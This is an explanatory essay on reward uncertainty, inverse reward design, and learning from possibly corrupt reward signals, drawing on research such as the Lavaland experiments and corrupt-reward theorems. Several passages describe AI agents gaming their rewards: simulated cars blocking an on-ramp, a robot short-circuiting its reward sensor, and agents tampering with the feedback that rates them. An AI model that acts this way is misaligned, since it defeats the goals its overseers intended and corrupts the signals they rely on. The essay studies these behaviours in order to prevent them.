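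The robot with the single message could also test whether the message system reverses what people type. The test would be worth 0.6 too, and the owner would not have to say anything about desks or shelves. A model that contains only candidate goals has no variable for the message system, so a robot using it would assign the test no value, even if its prior over goals matched the right-hand column exactly.

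Information about the true goal matters only if the agent might receive it. In Arbital's example, an agent's true utility function is either U₁ or U₂, depending on a coin that someone flipped inside a sealed box and then destroyed. If the agent can never find out how the coin landed, it will act as if it had the single utility function 0.5·U₁ + 0.5·U₂.

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, turn this into a theorem about an agent that can learn nothing about the true reward until its designer reveals it at some later time. They prove that the value of the agent's behaviour is the mean reward it collects while waiting plus its average ability, from wherever it ends up, to earn reward once it knows the goal. They compare the agent to an Uber driver without a passenger who parks near many likely customers.

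If the designer has the same probability p of revealing the goal at every step, the best behaviour before the answer is the behaviour that maximises a fixed reward:

R′(s) = (1 − p) R̄(s) + p E[V*_R(s)]

Here V*_R(s) is the most an agent could earn from state s if it knew the reward was R, and the expectation is over the candidate rewards. The agent also discounts the future more heavily, by (1 − p)γ instead of γ. If p is close to zero, only the mean reward matters. Otherwise, the second term gives the agent a reason to avoid actions it can't undo, such as throwing out the papers on the desk. An agent with a fixed reward can therefore behave like an uncertain agent even when there is something to learn, but the fixed reward is no longer the mean of the candidates, and this works only until the uncertain agent learns which candidate is correct.

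People also have a reason to behave differently around a robot that can still learn, which they would not have if its reward were already fixed. In the paperclip example, someone with θ = 0.49 slightly prefers staples, so making two staples is worth 1.02 to them and making one of each is worth 1. But if they make two staples, the robot will then make 90 more, worth 45.9. If they make one of each, it will make 50 of each, worth 50. They do better to give up 0.02 at first and show the robot more clearly what they prefer. In the best joint strategy that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

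### Attitude to risk

A robot might reasonably prefer a safe option to a gamble with a slightly higher average reward. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) compares a car that detects a strange object in the road with a robot vacuum that encounters a new floor pattern. Both are unsure what reward applies, but only the car has to treat the unknown as a hazard.

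Their method balances a policy's expected return against its conditional value at risk, which is the average return over a chosen share of the worst cases. For the desk and shelf, we can use the worst 30 percent of cases and weight the two quantities equally. Tidying both places has an expected value of 0.8 in either version. If the wishes are independent, the worst 30 percent of cases average −0.6, since in most of them one unwanted act cancels out one wanted act. The combined score is 0.1, and the robot tidies both. If both requests depend on the same message, the worst 30 percent average −2 and the combined score is −0.6. Tidying only one place scores −0.3 in both versions, so the robot does nothing in this version. A robot with a fixed reward of 0.4 per act would tidy both places in either version, because its total reward would be 0.8 with certainty.

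Brown and colleagues allow the distribution over rewards to come from a prior, from demonstrations or from a proxy reward. The method works the same way for each source, but its result depends on whether the designer places the uncertainty in the reward or in the environment. For each candidate reward, the method first averages over chance events in the environment, and only then evaluates the worst candidates. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that tidying the desk is worth −1. If the designer describes this as an accident, such as knocking over a lamp, the method averages it away and gives a safe 0.4. If the designer instead describes it as a possible wish of the owner's, the −1 appears among the worst candidates, even though the probabilities and stakes haven't changed. There may be good reasons to treat the two cases differently, since an owner might forgive bad luck more readily than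 a robot that worked against their wishes, but the designer should make that decision deliberately.

How the robot looks for the worst case also matters. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe finding the worst candidate reward either for a whole plan or separately at each step. Suppose the owner wants exactly one of the two places tidied and the robot doesn't know which. Tidying both is worth 0 under either candidate, so the whole plan's worst case is 0. If the robot evaluates each act separately, it ignores the correlation between them and counts −1 for the desk and −1 for the shelf, although no possible owner objects to both. In the researchers' tests, the step-by-step method nevertheless made the robot more reliable at avoiding lava, which they attribute to having only a limited sample of candidate rewards.

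### Comparing value across goals

Averaging over goals requires their values to be on the same scale. Suppose a robot is unsure which of two goals its owner has. Under goal 1, which has a probability of 0.8, clearing the desk is worth 1 and clearing the path to the door is worth 0. Under goal 2, which has a probability of 0.2, clearing the desk is worth 0 and clearing the path is worth 10. The desk has an expected value of 0.8 and the path has an expected value of 2, so the robot clears the path. If every value under goal 2 were divided by ten, an owner with that goal would make the same choices, but the path's expected value would fall to 0.2 and the robot would clear the desk.

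Boutilier (2003) described this problem for agents that make decisions for users whose preferences they don't fully know. He calls the average over candidate utility functions "expected expected utility", notes that the resulting decisions depend on how each function is represented, and uses the axioms of decision theory to examine when the average makes sense.

Cautious planning adds a second difficulty. Adding a constant to all of one goal's values makes no difference to a robot that maximises expected value, because it raises every option equally. But it can change the choice of a robot that picks the option with the best worst case. With the original values, the desk and the path tie at 0. If we add 5 to all of goal 2's values, the desk wins by 1 to 0. If we add 5 to all of goal 1's values instead, the path wins by 5 to 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore conclude that a risk-averse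 robot needs a reference point, such as its starting position, that has the same value under every candidate goal.

Philosophers including William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord have worked on the same problem for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* defends the view that such a person should weight how strongly each theory favours an act by the probability of that theory, add up the results, and choose the act with the highest total. This treats moral uncertainty much like uncertainty about facts, and it works only if a unit of value in one theory is comparable with a unit in another. That comparison is hard to make between, for instance, a theory that counts total well-being and one that counts average well-being.

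One way to avoid the comparison is to follow only the most likely theory. A robot that did this would clear the desk whatever the scale of goal 2, but in the earlier example it would also heap the furniture on the bed. Another way is to normalise, for example by rescaling each goal's values so that its best option is worth 1 and its worst is worth 0. With only two options, this always picks the one that the more likely goal favours. It also discards real differences in how much is at stake. For example, the 10 might reflect the fact that the path to the door is the owner's fire escape.

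The result of normalising also depends on which outcomes the designer includes. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post on the Alignment Forum, considers an agent with two actions. One leads to a single known world and the other to a lottery over many worlds. The decision then depends only on the value of the known world and the expected value of the lottery. If the designer normalises over every possible world, the scale can depend on worlds that barely affect the choice.

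If we keep the original numbers, an unlikely goal with enormous stakes can determine the choice. Suppose we add a third goal with a probability of 0.001 that values some other act at 10,000. That act then has an expected value of 10, which is higher than that of any other act. *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker, 2024) discusses this problem for moral theories, along with possible responses such as limits on the size of values, risk aversion, and normalisation.

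A robot with a fixed goal and an uncertain signal seems to avoid these problems. Suppose its goal is to save the owner time, and a sensor reports that clearing the path would save 10 minutes. The sensor might be reading ten times too high, in which case the true figure is 1 minute. The robot can compare the two possibilities because both are in minutes, and it can check the sensor against a clock. No such check would show how many units of goal 1 are worth one unit of goal 2.

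But the robot avoids the problem only because the designer has already chosen the unit. Even if the fixed goal is "do what they want", the designer still has to write R(s, a; θ) for every θ, and this function puts all the candidates on one scale. In the paperclip example, one paperclip and one staple are together worth 1 whatever θ is. This rules out the possibility that one owner cares ten times as much about office supplies as another owner does.

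The owner's behaviour might reveal the scale. In the observation model of *Inverse Reward Design*, multiplying a candidate reward by ten has the same effect on the predicted choice of proxy as multiplying the rationality parameter β by ten. An owner with more at stake makes fewer mistakes, so a robot could in principle estimate the stakes from how often the owner makes them. But it has to assume that β is the same whichever goal the owner has. If people with goal 2 are just more careful, the robot will mistake their care for higher stakes.

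## How can an agent infer the intended goal from a proxy reward?

An agent can infer the intended goal from a proxy if it has a model of how the designer chose the proxy. In the dust sensor calculation, this model was two assumed probabilities of buying the sensor, 0.9 for one kind of owner and 0.3 for the other. Inverse reward design calculates such probabilities from how well each proxy would have worked in the situations the designer had in mind.

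Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain inverse reward design with the example of Alice, an engineer whose robot has to travel to a target. Alice expects dirt paths and lawns, so she rewards the robot for arriving quickly and staying off the grass, and she tests this reward on maps that contain only dirt, grass and targets. Later the robot encounters lava, which Alice never considered. Her reward function gives lava an arbitrary value, so a robot that takes the function literally may drive into it. A robot that uses inverse reward design infers that Alice's tests would have gone equally well whatever she thought of lava, so her reward function is no evidence of whether she wants the robot to avoid it.

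People interpret language in a similar way. If someone says some of the apples are red, we usually conclude that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. The robot likewise considers what else Alice could have written and what each alternative would have made it do.

### From the proxy to a posterior

The method describes each route by its features, such as the number of steps and the number of grass cells. A reward function is a list of weights, one per feature, and a route's reward is the sum of its features multiplied by their weights. Let w̃ be the weights Alice writes and w* the weights that express what she wants. Let φ̃ be the average features of the robot's behaviour when it follows w̃ in the training environment M̃. The observation model is:

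P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃)

The product w*·φ̃ is the true value of the behaviour that the proxy produces in training, and the rationality parameter β sets how strongly this value affects Alice's choice. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior for each candidate w:

P(w* = w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Here P(w) is the candidate's prior probability, and Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w·φ) over all the proxies Alice could have written.

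For example, suppose the training map has a shortcut across the grass that saves two steps, each worth 1. Alice can write a proxy that sends the robot along the dirt path or one that sends it across the grass, and she writes the first. If her true penalty for crossing the grass is 3, the shortcut is worth 1 less than the path, and with β = 1 she would write this proxy with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73. If the penalty is only 1, the shortcut is worth 1 more than the path, and the probability is 0.27. A robot that initially considered the two penalties equally likely would now assign probability 0.73 to the higher one. With β = 3, it would assign 0.95.

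Without Z(w), the method would favour any candidate that assigns a high reward to every route. But Z(w) is hard to compute, because Alice could have written infinitely many proxies, and finding out what the robot would do under each one means solving a planning problem.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use two approximations. The first replaces the full sum with a random sample of proxies:

Ẑ(w) = exp(β w·φ_w) + Σᵢ exp(β w·φᵢ)

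The φᵢ are the features of the behaviour that each sampled proxy produces. The robot calculates these features once and reuses them. The first term comes from the behaviour the robot would choose if w itself were the proxy. The researchers found that including this term helped. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) suggests that this is because the largest term dominates a sum of exponentials, and no behaviour scores higher on w than the behaviour optimised for w.

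The second approximation integrates over the routes ξ that the robot could take instead of the proxies that Alice could write:

Z(w) = (∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ)^β

This turns the problem into inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations of good behaviour. The robot works out what it would do on the training map if it followed Alice's proxy. It then infers what she wants as if she had demonstrated that behaviour β times. In this version, the numbers Alice wrote affect the inference only through the behaviour they produce.

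### Lava and the worst case

No route on the training maps crosses lava, so the lava weight is always multiplied by zero. It has no effect on exp(β w·φ̃) or on Z(w), and its posterior is the same as its prior. Suppose weights of −10 and +10 are equally likely. On a new map, the robot can save two steps, each worth 1, by crossing a single cell of lava:

| Route | If lava is −10 | If lava is +10 | Mean | Worst case |
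|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the lava | −8 | 12 | 2 | −8 |
| Go round | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A robot that maximises the mean reward will cross the lava, as if it were certain that lava is worth 0, but one that plans for the worst case will go around it.

The result of any worst-case plan depends on the reference point, which here is going round the lava. If we count crossing as 0 instead, going round is worth 8 if lava is bad and −12 if lava is good, so the same cautious robot drives into the lava. We can't use the posterior to choose the reference point, because adding the same amount to the features of every route leaves all the training behaviour unchanged.

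Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested three reference points. The first is the robot's starting position, so a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. The second is the average features of the robot's training behaviour. The third adjusts each candidate for the total reward the map offers. The second worked best, and the researchers think this is because the test maps were similar to the training maps, so the robot could usually find a familiar kind of route. They expect the best choice to vary with the situation.

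### The Lavaland experiments

The test environment, Lavaland, is a grid in which the robot moves up, down, left or right. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps were 66.5 percent dirt, 28.5 percent grass and 5 percent lava. The experiment measured the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell.

In two of the four conditions, the robot had features that directly indicated the terrain. One tested side effects, using a lava indicator that was never active in training. The other tested reward hacking, using two sensors that always agreed in training. On the test maps, one sensor registered lava as a target and the other registered it as grass. A robot with a proxy based on the first sensor could treat lava as its target. Because the same weights on the other sensor would have worked equally well in training, a robot using inverse reward design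 went to a target that both sensors confirmed.

The other two conditions had no lava indicator. The robot observed each cell as 50 numbers, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The intended rewards were 1 for a target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In the raw-observation condition, the researchers fitted a linear reward function to 1,000 examples of these terrains. In the classifier condition, a program first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the proxy reward was based on the label.

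Robots that combined inverse reward design with worst-case planning entered lava much less often overall than robots that followed the proxy literally. Results were similar with raw observations and terrain indicators, but every method did much worse with the classifier.

The classifier had no label for lava, so it labelled each lava cell as dirt, grass or a target. With many lava cells on a map, it was fairly likely to label at least one as a target, which then attracted the robot. The inference was also harder, because the robot had to find a linear function of the 50 numbers that explained behaviour planned from the labels, and also work out how uncertain to be about that function. The first of these tasks was much easier when the proxy was already a linear function of the numbers.

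Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose the proxies themselves instead of getting them from a real designer, and in the indicator conditions they chose them at random. One conference reviewer of their paper asked for a realistic problem in which a person supplies the reward, and another asked how to choose the prior. The choice of prior is important because the robot's beliefs about lava come entirely from it.

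*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) extended the method to designers who write a separate proxy for each training environment. The robot multiplies the likelihoods of all the proxies to infer one true reward. Hadfield-Menell describes a study in which 30 people used sliders to set rewards that would reproduce a given route on each of five grid maps. Compared with setting one reward for all five maps, setting a separate reward for each map was faster, gave the robot lower regret on 100 new maps, and was rated easier to use (5.49 out of 7, compared with 2.35). A study with 60 people and a simulated robot arm had similar results. But the participants were copying behaviour that the researchers showed them, which is probably easier than writing a reward for a goal of one's own.

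### What the method takes for granted

In inverse reward design, the robot is uncertain only about the goal. It considers many possible values of w*, but assumes it knows Alice's competence β, her training environment and how she thinks the robot plans.

Suppose the robot's record of the training environment wrongly includes a map that Alice never saw, on which crossing lava saves two steps. Her proxy gives lava no weight, so it would have sent the robot across. If the only alternative was a proxy that sent the robot around the lava, and β = 1, a designer who valued lava at −10 would have written Alice's proxy with a probability of about 0.0003, while one who valued it at +10 would almost certainly have written it. The robot therefore becomes 99.97 percent sure that lava is good. Worst-case planning helps little because the robot plans with a finite sample of candidate rewards, and with 100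 samples there is a 97 percent chance that none of them counts lava as bad. The opposite mistake, leaving out some of Alice's tests, is less dangerous because it makes the robot avoid terrain that she had checked.

Suppose Alice was in a hurry and picked the grass proxy at random, but the robot assumes she chose competently, with β = 3. It becomes 95 percent sure that grass has the higher penalty, even though her choice gave it no information about the goal. If her proxy for a second, similar map also happens to keep the robot off the grass, it becomes 99.8 percent sure. The robot could try to infer β along with the goal, but the basic method doesn't do this.

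A single value of β also can't describe a designer who makes the same kind of mistake every time. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) point out that inverse reward design assumes a proxy that leads to nearly optimal behaviour, but the proxies in their test environments don't. In one environment, the designer wants traffic to flow freely and rewards a high average speed, and the self-driving cars learn to block the on-ramp so that no other vehicles can join the highway. A robot that trusted this designer would count blocking the ramp as a demonstration of what the designer wants. The owner of the household robot could cause a similar error by buying the dust sensor without watching how the robot behaves with it.

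The assumption about how the robot plans is more flexible, because the designer's model of the robot can in principle be any rule that turns a reward into behaviour. For example, with an accurate model of the simulated bird's limitations, the method could infer that the novelty reward led to a lot of worm-eating.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. Worst-case planning avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, so the robot would stay away from a giant pot of gold. They assume the designer's errors are independent and not systematically biased. They also use only linear rewards, and the method can't be expected to work if no candidate comes close to the true reward. For example, if the robot saw terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, a weighted sum of the three colours would probably not capture what Alice wants.

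### Asking the designer

A robot that is unsure about lava could ask the designer about it. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) turns reward design into a series of questions. For each question, the designer chooses from a small set of reward functions, and the robot updates its posterior with the same observation model as before.

In one example, Alice is designing an assistant that books flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward until the assistant picks the best flight in training, a $7 nonstop, but she forgets to penalise overnight flights because the assistant never wrongly chose one. The assistant can learn about this preference by asking her to choose between two reward functions that ignore layovers. One leads to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. Neither flight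 is her favourite, but her choice of the $8 flight shows she cares about flying by day. Ordinary inverse reward design would have missed this because it learns only which behaviour she considers best.

The robot selects the question with the highest expected information gain, which is how unpredictable the answer is now minus how unpredictable it would be if the robot knew the true reward. The subtraction rules out questions that are hard to predict only because Alice would answer them almost at random. In tests with 20 questions, this approach led to lower regret in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design and often identified the true reward exactly. The designers were again simulated, and the robot knew their β. When the true reward was quadratic but the robot considered only linear ones, it became confident but still performed badly.

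Questions about rewards don't solve the lava problem either. Mindermann and colleagues note that if a feature such as lava is absent from the training environment, the method can't infer its weight, because every available reward function produces lava-free behaviour there. A later extension, *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), uses the same kind of question.

In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) have the robot propose new environments instead. The designer checks how the current reward works in the proposed environment and revises the reward. The robot treats each revision as new evidence and picks the environment it expects to learn most from. They tested this in a simulated driving task, where a car had to merge into the left lane without hitting other vehicles or traffic cones. The robot's proposals led to better rewards than random environments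 or the most crowded ones did, both with simulated designers and with 14 robotics experts from the researchers' own institution. Some of the most useful environments looked easy, such as a nearly empty road with two other vehicles where the car crashed.

This method can reveal the lava problem only if the set of possible environments includes lava. He and Dragan warn that if the robot ends up somewhere very different from anything in that set, it can still fail in ways nobody anticipated. The method is also slow, because the robot has to solve a planning problem for every combination of candidate reward and candidate environment.

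### When the evidence conflicts

A designer's reward may not be the only evidence about the goal. In *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) consider a person who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. She may have mentioned toast to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily but give in to temptation. Either way, there is an error in at least one of the two observation models, which relate her words and her choices to what she wants.

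Multiplying the likelihoods can then give absurd results. Suppose her statement has a probability of 0.95 if she wants toast, 0.001 if she wants cake and 0.05 if she wants soup, while her eating habits have probabilities of 0.001, 0.95 and 0.05. The products are 0.00095 for toast, 0.00095 for cake and 0.0025 for soup. If the three began equally likely, the robot now assigns a 57 percent probability to soup, even though soup was unlikely given either source alone.

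Krasheninnikov and colleagues want the robot to become less certain when its sources conflict. It should consider the possibility that each source is right about some features, and also every trade-off between the two sources. For example, suppose an assistant can book a nine-hour flight for $1, a five-hour flight for $2, a two-hour flight for $6 or a one-hour flight for $9. One source gives a weight of −1 to each dollar and −9 to each hour, which favours the $9 flight. The other reverses the weights, which favours the $1 flight. Taking one weight from each source gives equal weights, which favour the $2 flight. The $6 flight wins only at a trade-off between equal weights and the first source's weights, such as −4 per dollar and −6 per hour. The assistant should consider all four flights and ask the user which to book.

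If the two sources agree about what to do, the robot should generally do it. When both imply that it should wash dishes with soap, it doesn't need to ask about soap. But this makes the robot less robust if both sources are wrong in the same way. The proposed method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, looks for rewards that would explain behaviour between what the two sources recommend. In a small test environment, it balanced caution and usefulness well. It allows for the possibility that an observation model is wrong, but doesn't try to find out which one.

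### Larger problems

Recent methods have applied parts of this idea to problems too large for the original calculation. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues keep the designer's proxy and learn a correction to add to it. They train a policy on the proxy, ask whether its behaviour is better than that of an ordinary base policy, update the correction, and repeat. The correction mainly lowers rewards that were too high. In simulations of traffic, pandemic restrictions, insulin treatment and a tomato-watering task, the method matched or beat every alternative they tested and generally needed fewer comparisons. They generated the answers to these comparisons from the true reward, with some noise, instead of asking people. The method doesn't assume that the designer was competent, but it replaces the posterior with a single best estimate, so the robot doesn't track its remaining uncertainty.

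Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, keep the worst-case planning and drop the probabilities. They consider every reward function that has a given correlation r with the proxy under a base policy. For any new policy, the lowest true reward that these functions allow is:

M + V r m − V √(1 − r²) √(χ² − m²)

M and V are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward under the base policy. The proxy is rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy, and m is its mean under the new policy. The term χ² measures how much the new policy changes the share of time spent on each state and action.

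In the household owner's record of 100 days, M is 0.55, V is about 0.50 and r is about 0.70. A high reading counts as 1 and a low one as −1. Suppose the robot makes high readings more common, on 90 percent of days instead of 50, without changing anything else about either kind of day. Then m is 0.8, χ² and m² are both 0.64, and the penalty is zero. The room is usable on at least 0.55 + 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.8 = 83 percent of days. Covering the sensor would lead to a state that never occurs in the record. The correlation doesn't constrain outcomes in such states, so the worst case is arbitrarily bad, and the robot leaves the sensor alone.

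Liu and colleagues trained neural networks with this objective on the same four kinds of problem and on a language model. Their policies had better worst-case results than earlier methods and earned competitive amounts of true reward. To make the robot less cautious, they tried a version that considers only linear combinations of known features, but its advantage shrank when the true reward depended on other features.

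This approach also treats the goal as uncertain and the proxy's reliability as known. The correlation r specifies that reliability, as β did in inverse reward design. Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose r. They used values from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin treatment.

The robot must also recognise when a state is new. Liu and colleagues train a separate network to estimate how much more often the new policy visits each state than the base policy does. They found that an earlier method still entered unfamiliar states partly because its network had too little training. In the pandemic and insulin problems, their own network detected no unfamiliar states, which they say could mean it missed rare ones. A worst-case planner can't avoid a new danger that the robot mistakes for something familiar, as when the Lavaland classifier labelled lava as a target.

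## What can an agent learn when its reward signal may be false?

A robot that uses inverse reward design knows how its designer chose the proxy. Suppose a robot knows much less. Its reward readings are right in most situations and wrong in a few, and it can't tell from a reading whether that reading is right. Everitt and colleagues proved that such a robot can't reliably learn the true reward without assumptions about the errors, and they identified some assumptions that are enough.

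### The corrupt-reward model

The model adds one function to an ordinary decision process. Every state s has a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1, and a corruption function C_s converts it into the reward that the agent observes there:

R̂(s) = C_s(R(s))

C_s leaves the true reward unchanged in an honest state and replaces it with a different number in a corrupt state. The agent always knows its current state but doesn't know R or C, so it has goal uncertainty about R and reliability uncertainty about C.

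In the boat race, C raises the observed reward on the lagoon loop, where the true reward is 0, and leaves it unchanged elsewhere. Everitt and colleagues' example of a faulty sensor is a house robot that short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower, where C turns every true reward into 1. An agent that hijacks its own reward channel also enters states where the observed reward is 1 regardless of the true reward. The model represents all three cases the same way and does not cover why an agent might tamper with its reward.

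The shower gives the same false reading every time, so its errors don't average out as random noise does. The signal therefore violates the unbiasedness condition that de Font-Reaulx's convergence result depends on.

The researchers judge an agent by its regret, which is how much less true reward it earns than it would by following the best policy for the true situation. Its worst-case regret is its highest regret across the worlds it considers possible. Each world is a combination of true rewards, corruption and effects of actions.

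### Two worlds with the same readings

Suppose the agent can't rule out any true reward function or any corruption function. For every world with R and C, there is then a mirror world with these functions:

R⁻(s) = 1 − R(s)

C⁻_s(x) = C_s(1 − x)

The mirror world replaces the true reward R(s) with 1 − R(s), and its corruption function undoes this reversal before applying C. The observed reward is therefore C_s(1 − (1 − R(s))) = C_s(R(s)). The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way.

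Let M and m be the most and the least true reward that any policy can earn over t steps in the original world. An agent that earns G in the original world earns t − G in the mirror world, where the best policy earns t − m. Its regret is therefore M − G in the original world and G − m in the mirror world. These add up to M − m, so at least one is (M − m)/2 or more. This applies to the world where M − m is largest, and that difference is the most regret any policy could have, so every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the maximum.

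For example, suppose a robot has 100 steps to divide between showering and baking cakes. Its reward reading is 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. If the readings are right, each step in the shower earns 1 and baking earns nothing. In the mirror world, the rewards are swapped. A robot that always showers risks a regret of 100. One that divides its time equally has a regret of 50 in either world, and no policy can guarantee less. Spending more time in either room won't help the robot learn which world it is in, because the readings will stay the same.

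Everitt and colleagues don't find this surprising, since a reading has no connection to the true reward if the corruption can take any form. The theorem is still useful because it means any method for learning from possibly false rewards must assume something about the corruption.

### Why treating reward as evidence can fail

The researchers next make the problem much easier by assuming that at most q of the risky states are corrupt, where a risky state is one that the designers haven't guaranteed to be honest. They also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other and stay in any state, and that high rewards are common. Specifically, for any number δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the risky states have a true reward below δ, so at least half of them have a true reward of 0.5 or more.

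They then compare two Bayesian agents. One maximises the expected observed reward. The other maximises the expected true reward and uses readings only as evidence, with a joint posterior over the goal and the corruption. The second agent seems much safer, since it will avoid a state that it thinks is corrupt. But there are environments of this easy kind, with q = 2, in which both agents can suffer a long-run average regret of:

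1 − 1/(number of risky states)

Suppose there are ten risky states with readings of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, and at most two of the readings are false. The evidential agent visits all ten. It thinks false readings are rare, so it goes to the state with a reading of 1.0 and stays there. But in one possible world, that state is actually worth 0.1, and the state with a reading of 0.1 is worth 1.0. Only two states are corrupt in this world, high rewards are still common, and the agent sees the same readings as it would if none were false. It earns 0.1 per step when it could have earned 1, so its average regret is 0.9, or 1 − 1/10.

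A more suspicious agent might prefer the state with an observed reward of 0.7, but that reading could also be the false one. The agent can't correct its choice because it learns about each state's reward only while it is in that state, and staying longer only gives it the same reading again.

The proof for the evidential agent requires a prior that gives every possible world a probability above zero. It also requires that, in at least one possible world, the agent strictly prefers a single state once it has seen every state's reading. Almost all priors meet the second condition, but some very uniform ones leave a tie.

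This is a worst-case result. The evidential agent maximises its average performance under its own prior, so no agent does better by that measure. If false readings of 1.0 are in fact rare, it will usually do well. The worst case matters because corrupt states are often the ones that attract an agent, like the lagoon and the shower. The theorem also doesn't apply if the agent knows exactly how the readings relate to the true reward, since it could then correct them.

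### Checking one state from another

The agent can do much better if it can learn about a state's reward while it is somewhere else. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether it is good to stand in the shower. Everitt and colleagues call this decoupled feedback, and they assume that corruption depends on where the agent is when it receives a report, not on which state the report describes. A robot that short-circuits in the shower may mishear everything it is told there, but it hears correctly in the kitchen.

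If at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's true reward by observing it from one safe state or from more than 2q states. An observation from a safe state is always correct. With observations from more than 2q states, at most q are wrong, so the majority are correct.

In the paper's example, there are two states, each worth 0 or 1, and at most one of them is corrupt:

| Feedback | Reports received in state 1 | Reports received in state 2 | True rewards still possible (state 1, state 2) |
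|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | State 1 is worth 0, state 2 is worth 1 | State 1 is worth 0, state 2 is worth 1 | (0, 1) |
| Ordinary | State 1 is worth 0 | State 2 is worth 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |

With decoupled feedback, any answer other than (0, 1) would mean both states were corrupt. With ordinary feedback, the 0 from state 1 or the 1 from state 2 could be false, so the agent can rule out only (1, 0). The theorem requires three reports when q = 1 because two might disagree, but two are enough here because they agree.

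Under the theorem's conditions, the evidential agent's average regret falls to zero in the long run. The same agent failed before, so the difference comes entirely from the data. However, the guarantee may take a very long time to apply. In the proof, the agent explores at random, and the upper bound on its expected learning time is about 8 × 10¹⁶ steps for a grid of 25 squares with five possible moves. Exploring more sensibly would presumably be much faster.

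The researchers think that stories about human life, or careful human evaluations given in a safe place, could realistically meet the conditions. Watching a supervisor act is less likely to meet them, because each action gives information only about states the supervisor could soon reach. The assumption about corruption suits sensor faults better than human bias, since a person who is wrong about showers will be wrong about them wherever the robot asks.

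Reports can also be wrong in the same way. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of automatic checkers for language models. One of those studies found that nine leading models used as judges gave only about as much information as two independent votes. A majority of the nine is weak evidence if most of them make the same mistakes.

An agent also has to use the extra data correctly. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) turns the mirror-world problem into a game for language models. One of two buttons is worth a point, and a scorekeeper reports each result. The reports are accurate for four rounds. After that, the buttons may have swapped values, the scorekeeper may have started reversing every result, both changes may have happened, or neither. The model also gets one verified record showing both the real and the reported result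 of a later round. Since a scorekeeper who starts lying never stops, this record is enough to tell whether the scorekeeper is honest.

Qwen2.5-72B identified every lying scorekeeper, but it also called an honest one a liar 38 percent of the time when nothing had changed and 58 percent of the time when the buttons had swapped. The 38 percent figure is more reliable, because the model also made some mistakes in the swapped case when the prompt stated the answer. When nothing had changed, the model correctly called the scorekeeper honest 84 percent of the time if the record was about round 5 but 40 percent if it was about round 6, though both records were equally conclusive. The models in this test date from 2024 and had to answer with a single letter, without writing out their reasoning, so newer models that can reason first may do much better.

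Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, built decoupling into the training algorithm. At each step, the agent samples two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, asks a supervisor about the other, and learns only from the supervisor's answer.

Suppose an agent chooses between tidying, which the supervisor rates 1, and pressing a button, which the supervisor rates 0. Pressing the button adds 10 to the next rating. An agent that learns from ratings of its last action sees 1 for tidying and 10 for pressing, so it learns to press. Now suppose the agent uses decoupling and presses the button half the time. Its questions about tidying get answers of 1 or 11, averaging 6, and its questions about pressing get 0 or 10, averaging 5. Tidying still has the higher average rating, by 1, so the agent learns to tidy.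 This works because the error is the same whichever action the question is about. If the button raised only the ratings for pressing it, decoupling wouldn't help.

The team tested this in a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples and the distance between two movable blocks stores the feedback:

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
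| Supervisor's approval, without decoupling | 18% | 13.4 |
| Supervisor's approval, with decoupling | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained directly on the true reward | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from using approval, which the agent maximised one step at a time instead of planning ahead. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. The approval came from a network trained on the true reward, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work with human supervisors who make mistakes.

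### Choosing at random among good options

An agent without a second source can protect itself by not aiming for the highest reading. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, proposed the quantiliser, an agent that chooses at random among good enough options. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) motivates the idea with a system that is tasked with making money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash.

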